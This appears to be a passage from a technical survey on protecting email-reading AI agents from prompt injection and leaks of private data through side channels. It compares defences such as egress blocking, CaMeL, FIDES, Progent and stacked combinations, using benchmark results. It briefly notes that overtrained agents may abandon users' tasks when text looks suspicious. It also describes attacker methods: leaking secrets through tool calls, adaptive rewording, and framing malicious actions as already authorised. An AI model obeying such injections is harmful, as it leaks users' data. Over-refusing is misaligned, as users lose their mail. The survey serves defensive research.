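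Developers therefore accept weaker guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems for controlling information flow tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, for instance through whether the program finishes. A stranger who could trigger many runs might learn a six-digit code in about 20. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions two ways to control such exceptions. One is to measure how much information leaks. The other is declassification, which makes each permitted release explicit so that the owner can audit it.

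Dongol's alternative, relative security, replaces the list of permitted releases with a comparison between the agent and an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent passes if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one doesn't. It still passes if an injection obtains the user's free times, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained them too, but it fails if the injection also obtains a password reset code.

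Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell a stranger whether a guess at a secret is right, so each exchange reveals only a yes or no. The definition would still accept an injection that reveals the whole secret at once, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have told them apart.

Both definitions protect the user's data, but neither stops the attacker from getting feedback. If a hijacked agent visits the same address regardless of the user's data, the visit reveals nothing about that data, but the attacker still learns that the message worked. Hiding this would require outsiders to see the same thing whether a filter blocked the message, the model ignored it or the model obeyed it. A mailbox that sends everyone the same automatic acknowledgement and does nothing else visible to outsiders would meet this requirement.

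### Default-deny egress

A default-deny egress policy blocks all network traffic leaving the agent's environment, except traffic to destinations the owner has approved. This completely removes the signal on the blocked routes instead of adding noise to it. It also works after the model has obeyed an attacker, as the list of permitted sites did in Lan and colleagues' tests.

Outsiders can still see traffic to approved destinations, including services where anyone can open an account. They can also see requests from software outside the boundary, such as chat apps that load previews. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that had a terminal with limited network access and a remote browser for carrying out tasks. Restricting the terminal does not restrict the browser's requests. Dongol's proofs assume that every tool call and read passes through the same control.

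Closing channels hinders some agents' jobs more than others. An agent that sorts mail needs to reach few destinations, while a research agent needs much of the web. Stored copies of pages can replace some of the research agent's live visits.

An owner can also leave an agent's tools available until the agent reads something untrusted. Dongol calls this a fence. A computer-checked proof shows that a fence prevents injected leaks if, at the first untrusted read, the software withdraws all the tools an injection could use and never restores them. The proof covers injections that each make a single tool call, and an attacker who sees the contents and order of outgoing messages but not their timing.

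Removing an agent's email tool too late leaves the channel open. If the agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret before it loses the tool, instructions injected through that email can make it send a message first.

Once a fenced agent has read an email, it can't reply until the software starts a new session that clears everything the model retained from the message. Otherwise, a person has to send the reply. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since an agent that can do nothing also passes, so Dongol advises checking separately that tasks still get done. Refusals must also be hidden from outsiders, because a blocked call that produces an error visible to the sender would give an attacker feedback.

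### Separating the reader from the actor

In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text and can only return values. An attacker therefore can't use hidden instructions to choose a tool, which removes the signals that come from attacker-chosen actions.

Injected instructions can still corrupt a value, for example by making a summary empty, and outsiders still see the planned actions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note that CaMeL, which builds on this pattern, has leaks of its own. CaMeL's developers demonstrated one leak through errors and another through indirect dependence on private data.

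Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion and increases token use vary widely. Its developers reported that an agent running o3 with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. A study by He and colleagues found a drop in completion of about 20% and a fivefold increase in tokens. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30% of harmless tasks with CaMeL and 80% without it. CaMeL probably reduces completion less for models that plan well, but the three studies also used different selections of tasks.

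### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data by whether it is trusted and by who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text that draws on both. FIDES can then block a sensitive action that untrusted data influenced, or a message to someone who may not read its contents.

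FIDES also hides untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. A second model reads the email and may answer only yes or no, so the email has at most one bit of influence over the plan. The second model then extracts the details, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading them.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

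| Task area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent and to 50% for FIDES. Many of these failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the checks blocked payments once the agent had read an untrusted file. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

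FIDES restricts where data goes, but not what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes or in what order. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the length of network packets from their guarantee. An owner who adopts such a system to protect against theft would still have to deal with those signals separately.

### Models trained to resist injection

Training makes attacks succeed less often, but when one does succeed, an outsider sees the same signal as before.

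Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include tests with repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote the figures for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The figures for the last two models come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
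|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63.0% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200; 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not reported | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not reported | 2.0% after 15 |

The tests differ too much to compare every row, but Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes that model as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. The product tests in that card cover coding, computer use and browsing, so the owner of an inbox agent has to extrapolate from them.

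OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates against direct injection and higher rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is the route a stranger uses against a silent agent.

The choice of training attacks affects how well a model resists new ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, which succeeded 69% and 33% of the time during training. The model trained on the more successful attacker's messages was easier to fool afterwards. The strongest unseen attack succeeded in 47.5% of attempts against it, compared with 27.5% against the other model. The researchers attribute this partly to the attackers rewording the same trick. Their own method rewards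 new strategies, and attackers who could revise their messages over many attempts succeeded 0% to 10% of the time against the resulting models on AgentDojo.

A more resistant model has little downside for the owner if it performs just as well on everything else. But crude training can teach an agent to abandon the user's task whenever outside text looks suspicious, and an agent handling an inbox would then miss mail.

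### Limiting and linking attempts

A limit on messages per sender gives the attacker fewer signals, though each is as clear as before. If one message can reveal at most one bit, ten messages can reveal at most half of a 20-bit secret.

The Opus 4.5 figures suggest how much limiting attempts might help. Attackers succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts, 34% within ten and less than 5% with one. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual 63% suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed early in others, where a limit does little.

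Limiting how many messages each sender can get through to an agent also affects honest people who send many. Holding messages over the limit for the owner to review delays a busy supplier's mail, and discarding them loses some of it. A fixed limit reveals little when a sender reaches it, because the sender already knows how many messages they have sent. A limit that tightens after a suspicious message reveals more, because the sender can infer whether the filter flagged that message.

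Attackers can use several addresses, so an owner may also want to compare messages across senders. In LLMail-Inject, a check for exact copies would have identified more than half of the attempts as repeats. But real attackers could easily vary their wording, and looser matching would also catch newsletters and standard invoices, so holding matching messages for review is better than deleting them. None of this detects an attacker who practises elsewhere and sends only one message.

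### Progent under an adaptive attack

Progent checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, but a language model writes and updates those rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit that model by presenting a malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised.

The study used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas, pairing each task with every attack goal in its area. The whole study was run three times.

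| Task area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent blocked most attacks, but under the standard attack it reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 45% to 27%. Each task also took about 15 times as many model calls. The office tasks don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the attacks in them even without it.

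The adaptive attack may have done worse on Slack because its gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent. He, Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the defence from attackers who revise their messages after seeing results. Narisetty and colleagues' attack was adaptive only in the first sense and used a single fixed template, so their experiment didn't measure the value of feedback. They propose side-channel probes for future evaluations but didn't include any in their own.

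### Stacking defences

Chen, Li and colleagues tested combinations of defences. They built 66 set-ups from 13 defences, including one set-up with no defence, and recorded 26,222 runs. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, with 40 harmless runs and 240 attacks per set-up. They also wrote attacks tailored to three of the combinations and ran each set of attacks 100 times.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Average time per harmless task | Standard attacks that worked | Tailored attacks that worked |
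|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 15 seconds | 13.3% | 14% to 44%, depending on the set |
| Markers around outside text, and a limited choice of tools | 77.5% | 23 seconds | 0.4% | 8% |
| Checks on tool calls, and cleaning of returned text | 50.0% | 935 seconds | 0.0% | 11% |
| Four defences: markers, two kinds of cleaning, and checks on tool calls | 5.0% | 11 seconds | 0.0% | 8% |

The four-defence combination looked perfect against standard attacks mainly because it stopped the agent from working. Against tailored attacks, it did no better than the pair in the second row, which kept the agent almost as useful as before. An automated attacker that could revise its message up to five times using earlier results succeeded on one task out of ten against both the four-defence combination and the second-row pair, and on one out of eight against the other pair.

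Of the 38 harmless tasks that failed with four defences, 30 failed because the defences interfered with each other. For example, one defence inserted markers into text, which changed a file's identifier to one that didn't exist. Keeping a record of where cleaned text came from raised the completion rate for harmless tasks from 5% to 35%, and still no standard attack succeeded.

This study doesn't test side channels either. Its automated attacker received the results of earlier attempts directly, which could show whether a filter had caught the message or which tools the agent had called. The researchers counted tool calls that could change something outside the agent, but some of these were part of the user's own task, and the count doesn't show who could have seen them.

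### Testing whether an agent is silent

To apply the idea behind noninterference, an owner can change one hidden thing, keep everything else the same, and compare what an outsider sees in each case. The test needs an outside email account, a web server whose log the owner can read, and made-up private data. Triggering tool calls from a test mode is better than trying to fool the model, because it reveals open channels even if the current model resists injection.

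| What to change | What to compare from outside |
|---|---|
| The private data, with the same incoming message | Requests, messages, counts and shared files |
| Whether a filter flags the message | Bounces, receipts, acknowledgements and delays |
| Whether the software allows, refuses or holds a tool call | Error notices, declined invitations and missing replies |
| Whether an attachment is readable | Notices to the sender, and the handling of other mail in the batch |
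| Whether the sender's earlier message was suspicious | The treatment of a later, ordinary message |
| The app in which the user reads the result | Image loads and link previews |
| Whether the agent runs on request or on a schedule | All of the above |

Each comparison needs repeating because agents vary from run to run. A signal that never appears in 30 trials could still occur in up to about 10% of runs. The owner should also check that the agent still completes ordinary tasks, since a broken agent would also produce no signal. Product updates can reopen a channel, so the tests are worth repeating after each update.

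### The dispute over hiding feedback

Supporters of hiding feedback argue that an attacker who learns nothing from a failure needs more attempts, which gives the owner more chances to notice. Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. Several defences that did well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82% of attacks from an adversary who could watch the agent and revise each message. The researchers' own defence let through 6.6%, up from 0% against fixed attacks. But the adversary also knew the defence and the user's task and could make many queries, so feedback accounts for only part of the difference.

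Critics reply that attackers can get feedback by rehearsing on a private copy of the agent, and that one success may be all they need. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence. The tailored attacks in *DEFENSE COMPOSER* support the critics' view, because they succeeded 8% to 11% of the time using knowledge of the defences, without any revision after failures. Critics add that an owner who relies on silence may put off fixing what the agent can do.

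Silence helps more when rehearsed messages seldom work on the real target. If each message has an independent 2% chance of working and the owner allows ten messages per sender, an attacker succeeds about 18% of the time. If feedback tripled the chance per message to 6%, the attacker would succeed about 46% of the time. Silence is therefore a poor substitute for a resistant model or a limit on attempts, and is most useful alongside both.

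The critics' argument is a good reason not to give up much to keep an agent silent. Withholding error notices from strangers is still worthwhile, even if some attackers don't need them, because it has little downside.

### An order of priority

The following order is a judgement, since no experiment has ranked these channels. It assumes the owner has already removed powers the agent doesn't need, because some attacks work without any feedback to the attacker.

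**1. Channels that also carry data.** These include web addresses that the agent writes, outgoing email, forms, shared files or calendars, and visible counts, which can reveal private numbers. Closing them prevents data theft even when the attacker's first message works, so it is worthwhile whichever side of the dispute is right. It also removes the attacker's clearest signs of success. The main tools are blocking outbound traffic by default (default-deny egress) and restricting recipients, with user approval for exceptions.

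**2. Signals from early stages.** Rejections based on content, visible filter decisions, error notices and refusals help an attacker work out why a message failed. Most are easy to hide by sending everyone the same acknowledgement and keeping errors in the owner's log. The main drawback is that someone has to check the quarantine for mail from honest senders.

**3. Fine timing.** Small differences in delay reveal very little if the agent reads its mail in batches. Dongol describes an even smaller leak, which few attackers could use. A user approves the exact text of one reply, and an injection tries to send a private value instead. The software allows this only if the value matches the approved text, in which case the reply goes out one step early. Batching will often be enough, and padding every action to the same duration is rarely worth the delay.

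A limit on messages per sender should accompany the first step, because it is easy to add and also restricts channels the owner hasn't found. Closing the timing channel should be a higher priority for an agent that acts within seconds of receiving a message and accepts thousands of messages from the same stranger.
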